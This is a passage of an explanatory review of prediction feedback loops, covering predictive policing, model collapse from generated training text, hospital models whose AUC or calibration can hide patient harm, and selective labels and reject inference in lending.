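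Ensign and colleagues tested the fix in simulations based on drug-crime records and estimated drug use in Oakland, California. Of the patrols split between the two busiest districts, the busier one should have received 57 percent. It received all of them under the ordinary urn model, while its share approached 57 percent under the corrected one. The fix also worked on a simulated version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although the predictions remained noisy.

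Crimes that residents report do not depend on patrols, and counting them greatly reduces the error, though Ensign and colleagues emphasise that it does not remove it. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, their formula gives the busiest Oakland district about 60 percent of the patrols, only 3 percentage points too many. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is uneven. They also warn that their fix might fail if the crimes officers find do not reflect the true rates. No weighting can recover crimes from a district that officers never visit.

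### Models trained on generated text

Language models can also supply their own training data, because people publish text that the models wrote and developers later collect it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines model collapse as the gradual decline of models repeatedly trained on their own output, and attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. A phrase that appears in one text in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 texts. If that sample replaces the old data, the next model cannot learn the phrase.

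*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if developers add generated text to the original data instead of replacing it. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that when too much generated text accumulates, the final model performs worse than one trained only on real data.

Hardt's results suggest that if each new training set contains 10 percent fresh human text and 90 percent output from the latest model, every round removes a tenth of the remaining error, halving it in about seven rounds. The fresh share can shrink over time if it does so slowly enough. If developers instead keep everything from earlier rounds and add new text in the same proportions, progress keeps slowing because the accumulated text dilutes each new batch. Each halving of the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the one before. These calculations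 assume unlimited samples, so they leave out the loss of rare phrases. They suggest that accumulation protects what a model has already learned from real data but corrects mistakes slowly.

### When the model is only one influence

Fresh text is an example of what Hardt calls a stable signal, a part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. His main result is that even a weak stable signal can eventually outweigh the model's influence. For example, if 90 percent of clicks depend on where a platform displays an item and 10 percent on the item's quality, repeated retraining can still lead the platform to rank items by quality. When the model's influence is too strong for ordinary retraining to settle, Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions or rescales the predictions after each round.

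A penalty that shrinks predictions preserves their ranking but not their values. On the sepsis ward with a slope of −1, a penalty that halves every retrained prediction stops the swings, but the prediction settles at 20 percent. At that level doctors treat nobody early, and 40 percent of patients go into shock. Developers who know the slope can convert the 20 percent back to the stable prediction of 30 percent, but without it they would have a steady model and no early treatment.

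The ranking can fail if groups respond differently. Suppose a hospital has two groups of patients, one whose risk follows the treating formula and another whose risk follows the withholding formula. The stable model predicts a 20 percent risk for both groups, although without the model one group's risk would be three times the other's.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) also allows for changes the model did not cause. A share α of the data comes from outside causes, and the remaining 1 − α responds to the model. The outside share weakens the feedback, so retraining can tolerate a larger ε, twice as large if half the data come from outside causes. But outside changes also move the stable model, and the extra loss from tracking it depends on the total distance it moves. Retraining works well when a population ages slowly and badly when changes are sudden and unpredictable.

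A pilot can also mislead because people in it may react differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the worst case the pilot group fulfils the predictions and the wider population defies them, so the model looks accurate until its full launch. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017 and a model that helps to decide which job seekers receive training. As the agency assigns more people to training, the mathematical upper limit on the model's error in the wider population rises, though the actual error could be much smaller. The agency therefore faces a trade-off between changing people's prospects and learning about them reliably. Rodemann and colleagues were surprised to find that retraining on the altered pilot data can lower this limit.

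### Which assumptions hold in practice

The convergence theorem requires a loss with a single well-defined lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. Retraining them may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* describes a simulation in which a small neural network, trained on real loan data, reached a stable point through repeated small updates. The borrowers' reactions were simulated, so the result is little evidence of how real applicants would behave.

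The assumption about ε, that similar models produce similar data, is harder to defend. In *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica argues that people may not react so smoothly. If an update makes a model more accurate but its predictions clash with what staff expect, staff may stop trusting it and make every decision themselves. A small change in the parameters would then cause a large change in behaviour. This seems a realistic worry in hospitals, where doctors can ignore an alert.

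The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, point out that traffic may adjust to a new navigation model within hours, while loan applicants may take years to adjust to a new lending model. A bank that retrains annually would be fitting each model to people who were still reacting to the last one. Researchers have developed versions of the theory in which the data also depend on earlier conditions, but Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no way to avoid the long wait for people to adjust when the data must come from real deployments.

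The theory also usually assumes that people can react to a model's exact parameters, which the public almost never sees. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a more realistic version, outcome performativity, in which each prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns. *Performative Prediction made practical* recommends concentrating on such cases, because organisations can often collect the necessary data from decisions they already make. The sepsis alert roughly fits this version, unless treating one patient leaves fewer nurses for others.

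The largest gap is in measurement. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has built D(θ) from real deployments. Researchers either invent the data or take a real dataset and add an assumed reaction. Measuring D(θ) directly would mean deploying many models and recording what followed each one, which would be expensive and, in medicine or lending, possibly unethical. In theory, a slope of −0.5 is safe for convergence and a slope of −1.5 is not, but no published measurement shows which is closer to the actual slope on a hospital ward.

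## Hospital prediction models in theory and simulation

Medical researchers lack measurements of how real wards respond to prediction models, so they have studied the two hospital loops through theory and simulation. Some calculate what follows from simple assumptions about treatment. Others alter some of the outcomes in real patient records, as if doctors had acted on a model. These studies show that a model can become more accurate while harming patients, or less accurate while helping them, but they can't show how often either happens.

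### A high risk of death does not make treatment useless

In Balcarcel and colleagues' hypothetical ECMO example, the hospital withholds ECMO because the model predicts a 9 percent chance of survival, and the retrained model later predicts zero. The problem starts before the retraining, because a survival rate from past records is an average over patients who received different treatments. Suppose that 30 of every 100 such patients received ECMO and nine of them lived, while the other 70 all died. The 9 percent is accurate for the whole group, but survival was 30 percent with ECMO and zero without it. Doctors may have chosen the fitter patients for ECMO, so 30 percent could be too high for the rest. Even so, a hospital that reads the 9 percent as the chance of survival with ECMO will withhold it from patients who have no chance without it.

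Balcarcel and colleagues point out that models that ignore treatment assume a consistent relationship between a patient's risk and the benefit of treatment. For a patient with end-stage heart failure who can't have a heart transplant, a high risk of death may well mean that ECMO is futile. A patient who has had a stem-cell transplant might have the same risk and still benefit from ECMO. A more accurate risk score would not help a doctor tell these two patients apart, because their risks are the same.

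The sepsis alert looks wrong because treatment worked, and doctors may then lose confidence in an alert that is preventing harm. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often doctors follow a model's recommendations, since poor accuracy could mean the model is working if doctors follow it closely. But it could also mean that doctors are following a bad model.

### When a rising AUC means harm

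In some cases, the direction in which the AUC moves is enough to tell help from harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved this for a deliberately simple setting with two groups of patients, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. They made three further assumptions:

- Before the model, the hospital treated everyone or no one.
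- With the model, the hospital treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a cut-off, and the two groups fall on opposite sides of it.
- The proportions of the two groups stay the same.

They call a model harmful if its use worsens the outcome for a group of patients, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after launch. This meaning of "self-fulfilling" is narrower than usual because it concerns how well the model ranks patients, not whether a particular prediction comes true. Their main theorem is that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling.

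In one example, a hospital offers palliative radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts have advised hospitals to use less of it. The hospital decides to reserve it for the patients most likely to be alive in six months, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

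In a hypothetical example of what happens to the AUC, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60 survive for six months whether or not they receive radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 25 without it.

| | Treat everyone | Treat only slow tumours (the model's policy) | Treat only fast tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 60 | 60 | 60 |
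| Survivors with fast tumours | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Overall survival | 50% | 42.5% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The model correctly ranks a survivor above a patient who died if the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one. Two patients with the same type of tumour tie, which counts as half a correct ranking. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model ranks 36 percent of pairs correctly and 48 percent are ties, for a score of 0.60. Under the model's policy, it ranks 46 percent correctly and about 44 percent are ties, for a score of 0.68. Fifteen more patients die under the policy, but the model scores higher because fast tumours have become more deadly.

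The last column shows the policy the hospital should have wanted, because it halves the use of radiotherapy without losing any patients. Its AUC is no higher than before, and a hospital that chose among these policies by AUC would pick the one that causes patient deaths.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in each version of their setting:

| What the model predicts | Whom the hospital treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
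|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival; the hospital treats patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| The same | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack; the hospital treats patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| The same | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The pattern follows from the assumption that only one group's treatment changes. A rise in AUC means the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart. In the radiotherapy case, patients with slow tumours get the same treatment as before, so a wider gap must mean that patients with fast tumours are doing worse.

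The earlier sepsis ward example belongs in the bottom row. Its AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.61 as early treatment prevented 20 cases of shock. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found the same pattern when they added simulated treatment to the records behind a published model. The measured AUC fell further when doctors treated flagged patients more often and when the treatment worked better, even though the model did not change.

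If the hospital reserves a treatment for patients with a good outlook, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC must stay the same or rise. So a hospital that once treated everyone, and then withdraws a useful treatment from the worse-off group, will always pass a check only for a falling AUC. This is true however accurate the model was on past data, so testing it beforehand on records from other hospitals doesn't protect against this harm.

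Van Amsterdam and colleagues varied the size of the treatment effect and how much it differed between the groups, to see whether a harmful model's AUC would rise only with unusual treatments. It also rose at ordinary values, in some cases by more than 0.1. The calculations used no patient data. As a real example of the kind of policy they mean, they cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. They don't present evidence that the score has harmed anyone.

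The assumption about past treatment is the hardest to satisfy. ECMO machines are scarce, so a hospital is unlikely to have offered one to every patient who might benefit. The ECMO example therefore doesn't strictly fit the theorem. If a hospital used to treat half of each group, a new policy of treating only patients with a good outlook would change both groups' care. Suppose treatment adds 20 percentage points to survival in the group with the good outlook and 10 in the other. Survival then rises by 10 points in the first group and falls by 5 in the second. If the groups are the same size, more patients survive overall, but AUC could also rise because the gap between the groups widens.

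Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to later work. They recommend their table only for looking back at a model that a hospital introduced without proper evaluation, and would prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model. The radiotherapy example measures harm only by survival. Palliative radiotherapy is mainly meant to relieve symptoms, so a real evaluation would also have to measure pain and side effects.

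### Why perfect calibration can be a bad sign

A calibration check would catch the radiotherapy problem, at least at first, because the model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast tumours would survive and only 25 percent did. But the sepsis alert would fail the same check because it prevented shock. A calibration error after launch shows that something has changed, but the hospital still has to find out what changed.

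Van Amsterdam and colleagues' second result is that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for treatment decisions, although many hospitals would probably regard stable calibration as a success. A model that is well calibrated on the old records predicts each group's old outcome rate. If it is still well calibrated after launch, those rates haven't changed. Either the hospital is treating each group as it did before, or it has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference.

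Retraining can hide the harm, as it did in the hospital that withheld treatment. If the developers refit the radiotherapy model on the new records, it will predict 25 percent survival for fast tumours and pass every later calibration check, with its AUC still at 0.68. By the logic of the theorem, the refitted model changes nothing, but only because it is compared with a year when the hospital was already withholding treatment.

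The proof covers only two groups, and its conclusion is weaker when patients vary more. For example, a model might predict a 30 percent risk for each of 100 people, who all get a new treatment as a result. If the treatment lowers the risk to 20 percent for half of them and raises it to 40 percent for the rest, 30 people will still have the outcome, so the model will be perfectly calibrated even though half the patients are worse off.

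### Simulating a loop that causes deaths

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a cycle like the sepsis alert's, in which retraining on data from a successful period makes outcomes worse again. It distinguishes the effect of deploying a model from that of retraining it, and proves that a hospital can't estimate either without randomising the model's use or making further assumptions. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) uses the term "naive model replacement" for replacing a model with a refitted one without accounting for the old model's effects.

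Simulation avoids the problem because the researchers know every patient's original outcome. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop using the records of 31,269 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, about 10 percent of whom died. In the scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctor believes it and gives only palliative care, and the patient dies. The researchers changed those patients' recorded outcomes from survival to death and then updated the model.

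They tracked the false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model wrongly marked as likely to die, which began at 20 percent. After every update, they reset the model's cut-off to hold the rate at 20 percent on the data available to developers, which included the altered records. On a separate set of patients with unaltered outcomes, the rate kept climbing, while the AUC stayed about the same. The updates had raised predicted risks in general without much changing how patients ranked by risk.

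The best way to update the model depended on whether there was a feedback loop. Without one, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated, but with the loop, the old model did better. Earlier research on the Boston data had favoured refitting on only the latest year, because that adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, this was one of the worst methods, and keeping the original data slowed the damage from the loop.

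The harm depends on how much doctors trust the model. If they trust it fully in the simulation, every patient who would otherwise have survived but is wrongly flagged dies. With a death rate of 10 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent, that means 180 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, nearly tripling the death rate, which staff would surely notice. When the simulated doctors were more sceptical, the loop had much less effect. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how AUC can hide this kind of loop than of how much harm one is likely to do.

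### Simulating treatment that works

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022, published in a medical journal in 2023), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, focused on the opposite case, in which doctors act on a correct warning and the patient is saved. They used about 130,000 critical-care admissions to hospitals in New York and Boston. To simulate successful treatment, they took the records in which a model had correctly predicted a death or an acute kidney injury and changed 5, 10, 20, 50 or 75 percent of them to show that the event never happened.

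They simulated three situations. The ranges of losses below come from ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a summary of the journal version.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Doctors act on a model that predicts death, and developers retrain it once | 9 to 39 percent of specificity |
| A later model | Doctors act on a kidney-injury model, and developers then build a model that predicts death | 8 to 15 percent of specificity |
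| Two models at once | Acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, so the other's prediction is out of date | 1 to 28 percent of effective accuracy |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. The researchers set each model to catch 90 percent of deaths, so any deterioration would appear mainly as false alarms. The losses are relative, so the 39 percent figure represents a fall in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. That fall came after one retraining, when treatment had prevented only 5 percent of the correctly predicted deaths. For every 100 patients who would survive, false alarms rose from 56 to 73. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

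The loss is surprisingly large for such a small intervention, and another assumption may explain much of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff neglect some patients the model marks as safe, and that 1 percent of the patients it correctly clears die as a result. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die without a model, the model flags 90 of them, and treatment saves four or five. With a specificity of 0.44, the model also clears 396 of the 900 patients who would have survived, and about four of those die from neglect. Neglect therefore changes almost as many records as treatment does. The added deaths are also among patients who looked healthy, so a model that must still catch 90 percent of deaths would probably have to flag many more people to find them.

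Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damages a model even without neglect, but their main figures include neglect. They also describe the loss as directly proportional to how much doctors use the model and how well it works, which doesn't fit their results. Averaged across all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when treatment prevented 5 percent of predicted deaths, and to 0.41 when it prevented 50 percent. Making treatment ten times as effective increased the loss by only a little over half. We would expect this if the fixed 1 percent of neglect caused much of the damage at the lower rate.

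The scenario with a later model shows how one model can affect another that predicts a different outcome. The training data for the new model contained 1,074 deaths, and 404 of them came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. Preventing 5 percent of the correctly predicted injuries removed 18 of those deaths from the data, and preventing half removed 185. The AUC barely changed at the lower rate and fell from 0.86 to 0.83 at the higher one. Specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at the lower rate and to 0.54 at the higher one. The developers of the new model might not know that the kidney model had influenced their data.

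The results for two models used at the same time follow almost directly from the rules of the simulation. Once doctors acted on one prediction, the researchers counted the patient's other prediction as invalid, because it described a condition that had since changed. When doctors acted on 75 percent of correct warnings, this rule invalidated 5,841 of 23,053 predictions of kidney injury, or 25 percent, and 6,962 predictions of death, or 30 percent. Effective accuracy, which counts only valid predictions as correct, fell by 25 percent for kidney injury and 28 percent for death. In reality, giving a patient fluids might leave their risk of death much the same, and the prediction of death would still be useful.

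Vaid and colleagues found similar trends in both cities' data. No independent team appears to have repeated the three scenarios elsewhere. Ansari and colleagues' simulation supports the underlying mechanism, that successful treatment makes a model look worse. But they didn't retrain their model, so their results can't be used to check the size of the performance losses that Vaid and colleagues found. Vaid and colleagues also tried simple corrections, such as leaving out patients whose treatment the model had influenced, but these did not fully restore performance.

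### Retraining a model that nobody has used

More recent work seems at first to contradict this. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which emergency patients a hospital in Western Australia would admit, using only what staff record on arrival. They trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from the next six years. Without retraining, its average AUC was 0.875. Retraining every quarter raised this to 0.892, and every six months to 0.893. The average error in the predicted number of beds needed each day fell from 7.4 to 4.5 with quarterly retraining and to 4.0 with six-monthly retraining.

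Williams and colleagues ran the model "in silico" on old records and left real-world testing for later. Doctors had made every admission decision without seeing a prediction, so the newer data reflected changes in patients and practice but none of the model's effects. The worst quarter was early 2022, when the state had its first major wave of COVID-19. Retraining should help with a change like that. The study is good evidence that an unused model benefits from newer data, but it can't show whether the benefit would last once staff started acting on the predictions.

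*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a similar simulation for children. Without retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838. Never retraining is therefore not a safe solution to the problem Vaid and colleagues describe.

If the Australian hospital started using its model, a feedback loop could raise or lower admissions. Bed managers who expected many admissions might open another ward, and doctors might then admit patients they would otherwise have sent home. If the managers instead warned doctors that the hospital was filling up, doctors might discharge borderline cases. Either effect would probably be weaker than that of a sepsis alert, because Williams and colleagues intend the model to forecast the total number of beds needed, not to identify individual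 patients for admission. However, staff decide whom to admit, and they can change that decision more easily than they can change the course of a disease.

Records from hospitals that don't use a model can show the same pattern that a successful alert would produce. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes kidney-injury models built from the 2003 records of US veterans' hospitals and tested on patients admitted up to 2012. The AUC stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the rate of injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent. Nothing suggests that doctors were acting on these models, so the fall probably had other causes.

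### What the researchers assumed

In every one of these studies, the researchers supplied the response to the model themselves, even when they started from real patient records.

| Study | Observed | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Van Amsterdam and colleagues | Nothing | Outcomes in each group, the effect of treatment, and past treatment policy |
| Adam and colleagues | Patients' characteristics and deaths | How often doctors trust the model, and that a patient dies whenever they trust a false prediction of death |
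| Vaid and colleagues | Patients' characteristics, kidney injuries and deaths | The share of correct warnings that doctors act on and that prevent the outcome, the 1 percent of neglect, and that acting on one prediction invalidates another |
| Ansari and colleagues | Patients' treatments and outcomes | How often doctors add treatment after an alert, and how often it works |
| Williams and colleagues | Emergency visits and admissions | That predictions have no effect on admissions |

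For a loop like the sepsis alert's, the most important unknown is the share of correct warnings that prevent an event that would otherwise have happened. If doctors start treatment after 30 percent of correct warnings, and the treatment works one time in five, the share is 6 percent, close to the lowest rate that Vaid and colleagues tried. But doctors would have treated many of those patients without an alert. If that is true of two-thirds of them, the share is 2 percent, and Vaid and colleagues simulated no rates between zero and 5 percent.

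Few hospitals could calculate this share today. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. Hospitals could then count the warnings that doctors acted on, but they would not know how many of those patients would have received the same treatment without the warning.

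## Lending: learning only from approved loans

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, whereas a hospital can usually record what happened to a patient whether or not doctors acted on a warning. Because the lender sees outcomes only for the loans it approved, a problem known as selective labels, an error can persist no matter how many times the model is retrained.

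The gap in the records can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made to LendingClub, a US online lender, in 2012. Of these, 53,367 led to loans. None of the 180,903 applications with a credit score below 660 did.

### An error that retraining can't reach

Suppose a bank has salaried and self-employed applicants, and 90 percent of each group would repay a loan. The bank lends to a group only if its model predicts that at least 85 percent will repay. It starts with records of 200 old loans to each group. The self-employed borrowers took theirs out just before a recession, so only 160 of them repaid, compared with 190 of the salaried borrowers. Each year 1,000 people from each group apply for a one-year loan, and the developers then retrain the model on all the records.

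| Predicted repayment (percent) | Launch | After one retraining | After two retrainings | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 95 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90 |
| Self-employed | 80 | 80 | 80 | 90 |

The bank was too optimistic about salaried applicants, and lending to them corrected the error. It was too pessimistic about self-employed applicants, so it lent to none of them and learned nothing new about them. In two years it turned away 1,800 people who would have repaid. A calibration check in the second year would show almost no error, because the model predicted that 90.8 percent of borrowers would repay and 90 percent did.

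In the urn model of policing, officers still visit the neglected district on some days, which leaves some chance of correcting the predictions. A lender with a strict approval threshold doesn't have even that chance, because it never observes whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that the resulting error can be as large as the model allows, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. In their example, every applicant would repay, and 90 percent are of one type and 10 percent of another. The model has a single adjustable number, which raises the score of the smaller group and lowers the score of the larger one. With complete records, retraining sets the number to zero and the bank accepts everyone. If the number starts above zero, the bank accepts only the smaller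 group. All of them repay, so retraining pushes the number to its maximum and the bank keeps rejecting the other 90 percent. The example is contrived, but it shows that the convergence theorem for retraining does not rule out such errors when outcomes are missing.

### When the decision changes the borrower

A lending decision can also make someone a better or worse borrower, through what Pagan and colleagues call individual and feature loops.

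*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses a simple rule from earlier research, in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment, falls after a default and stays the same after a rejection. A bank that approves someone who can't repay therefore damages that person's chances of getting the next loan. Rejection may also lower the score, because a rejected applicant may apply to several other lenders, and each application can leave a "hard inquiry" on the person's credit file (She, Biswas and colleagues, *FairSense*, 2025).

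Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, measured whether a lower score by itself causes defaults. They used a scoring rule that counts several inquiries as one if they fall within 14 days. People whose inquiries fell just outside that limit had an extra inquiry counted against them, but should otherwise be similar to people just inside it. The extra inquiry lowered scores by an average of five points. It had no effect on default among people with clean records, but it raised the two-year default rate by 3.2 percentage points among people whose files already contained serious negative marks. Duarte and Fonseca calculate that at least 13 percent of the relationship between scores and default in the latter group is self-fulfilling.

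This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because the borrowers and defaults were real and the change in score came from an arbitrary rule. Duarte and Fonseca also show that a scoring company would want to limit these defaults if it aimed for accurate forecasts, but not if it aimed to separate defaulters from other borrowers. In the second case, the defaults its score caused would improve the company's measure of success, much as the AUC rose with the extra deaths in the radiotherapy example.

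The two problems need different remedies. The bank in the example would learn that it was wrong about self-employed applicants if it lent to some of them. But if years of rejections and high interest rates had weakened these applicants' finances, many of them would default, and the bank would conclude that it had been right all along.

### The subprime trap

Missing outcomes and high interest rates can reinforce each other. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) models a mainstream bank and a subprime lender that charges more. Loans to a majority and a minority group are equally profitable on average, but the mainstream bank greatly overestimates how much returns on loans to the minority vary. The bank must also keep the chance of a large loss below a fixed limit.

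For example, suppose a bank earns an average of $5 on a $100 loan and may accept at most a 5 percent chance of losing over $20. If returns follow a bell curve, the bank can lend only when it believes their standard deviation (a measure of spread) is at most (20 + 5)/1.645, or about $15.20. The true standard deviation for the minority group is $12, but the bank believes it is $18 and refuses to lend. A subprime lender with the same loss limit that charges enough to earn $10 on average can accept a standard deviation of up to about $18.20, so it lends.

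In the model, only the lender that made a loan sees how it turned out, so the mainstream bank never corrects its belief, and reliable borrowers keep paying the higher rate. Bouyamourn and Tolbert cite earlier research that found African-American and Hispanic borrowers concentrated at high-risk lenders even when they had relatively clean credit records. This finding fits the model, but also other explanations, including deliberate discrimination.

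The proposed remedy is a temporary subsidy or partial guarantee that covers enough of the mainstream bank's potential losses for it to start lending. Once the bank has seen enough repayments, it can continue without help, and competition pushes down the subprime rate. The subsidy can be small partly because, in the model, the bank's original belief carries only as much weight as one observed loan. In the example above, a single loan would reduce the estimate from $18 to about $12.70, whatever its outcome. A bank with decades of misleading records would probably need far more evidence to change its estimate.

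### A lender that approved loans without scoring

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studies selective labels using a simulation and a real lender's data. The simulation, called an acceptance loop, runs for 500 rounds. In each round, a model screens a new batch of artificial applicants and accepts those with a low enough predicted risk. The researchers then retrain the model on the repayment outcomes of everyone accepted so far. Because the applicants are artificial, the researchers also know whether the rejected ones would have repaid, and can train a comparison model on complete data.

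The main measure was the bad rate, the share of borrowers who fail to repay properly, among the safest-looking 20 to 40 percent of applicants. The model's bad rate appeared to be about 1 percent when tested on previously accepted applicants, but it was 21 percent on a representative sample. Training only on accepted applicants raised the true bad rate by an average of six percentage points compared with training on everyone. The model improved as its records grew, so the loop did not make it progressively worse, but it still performed worse than the model trained on everyone.

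The real data came from Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Monedo scored 57,626 applicants, accepting 39,579 and rejecting 18,047. It also granted loans to another 1,967 applicants without scoring them, to build an unbiased test sample. Among the borrowers it accepted by score, 39 percent fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 66 percent in the unscored sample.

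Those figures suggest that most of Monedo's rejections were correct. Kozodoi and colleagues put its past acceptance rate at 20 to 40 percent. If it was 30 percent, and the two samples are comparable, about 78 percent of rejected applicants would have fallen behind and 22 percent would have repaid. The acceptance rate in the data is 69 percent, much higher, but it can't be typical of all applicants, because even if all 18,047 rejected applicants had fallen behind, the overall bad rate would have been only 58 percent.

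### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap by estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. The simplest version counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter. On Monedo's data, this raised the bad rate on the unbiased sample to 31 percent, compared with 24 percent for a model that ignored rejected applicants.

Kozodoi and colleagues' own method is more selective. It discards the rejected applicants who look least like accepted ones, because any guess about them would be unreliable. It also discards those who look most like accepted ones, because they add little information. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants whose outcomes it can predict most confidently. A more powerful model trains on these predicted outcomes and the real repayment records, and the process repeats until performance stops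 improving.

The method reduced the bad rate on Monedo's unbiased sample from 23.9 to 22.1 percent and raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.82. In the simulation it recovered about a quarter of the loss from missing outcomes, though it helped only when the lender accepted fewer than about 20 percent of applicants. The best versions labelled no more than about a tenth of the rejected applicants. Labelling all of them made the training data more representative but added too many wrong labels.

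Guessed outcomes for rejected applicants were much more useful for testing a model than for training one. Kozodoi and colleagues drew a random outcome for each rejected applicant, with the odds set by an earlier model's score, calculated the new model's performance, and averaged the results over many draws. Testing on accepted borrowers alone typically misjudged the AUC by 0.12, compared with 0.01 for this method. They estimate that better training would add about $3 of profit to a $375 loan and that better testing would add $29, by helping the lender choose its acceptance rate. The $29 figure looks too high, since they also put the largest gain at 5.7 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on such a loan.

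Later work gives more reasons for caution about reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) returns to a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, 169 of whom defaulted. It concludes that the data can't determine the quantity that reject inference is supposed to correct. Without further assumptions, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2 to 61 percent. The paper also reports a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy but cause a collapse in recall, the share of relevant cases that a model finds.

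According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some specialists argue that any benefit from the practice is pure chance, while others see moderate improvements. They may disagree partly because outcomes are missing for different reasons. Monedo had automated its lending decisions, so its data contained nearly everything that determined who got a loan. If staff often overrule a model because of something they know about an applicant, the data won't contain the reason. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, an older statistical method designed for that situation did better than their own method once staff overruled more than about 20 percent of decisions.

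Some lenders check how rejected applicants repaid other debts instead of guessing how they would have repaid. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia evaluated this practice in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, using a nationally representative sample of credit records, and found that ignoring rejected applicants significantly affected forecast accuracy. But the method can't cover people whom every lender refuses. It may also mislead when another lender charged a higher rate, since the higher rate could have caused the default.

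In the method of Valdrighi and colleagues, the lender specifies a range for each rejected applicant's probability of repayment, rather than a single guess, and trains the model against roughly the worst case in that range. They prove that each retraining gives a result within a known distance of the one complete records would give, and the distance shrinks as the ranges narrow or the lender accepts more people. In their lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. The lender still has to know something about the people it rejects, because a range of 0 to 100 percent is always correct but gives a very weak guarantee.

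### Simulating years of lending

Using FairSense, the tool described earlier, She and colleagues simulated many rounds of lending under 768 combinations of lending policies and assumptions about credit scores for Black and White applicants in the United States. Across 6,844 simulated histories, the gap in approval rates between the two groups grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points. In about 17 percent of the combinations, it grew by at least 10 points on average.

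The bank either maximised profit or equalised approval rates among people who would repay. This choice explained 77 percent of the variation in how much the gap grew, while the size of the penalty for a default explained only about 1 percent. Surprisingly, the gap grew less when the bank maximised profit. A likely reason is that the fairness rule led the bank to approve more people with low scores, and their scores fell further if they defaulted. The percentages depend on the range of assumptions that She and colleagues tried, so they don't measure the importance of these factors in real lending.

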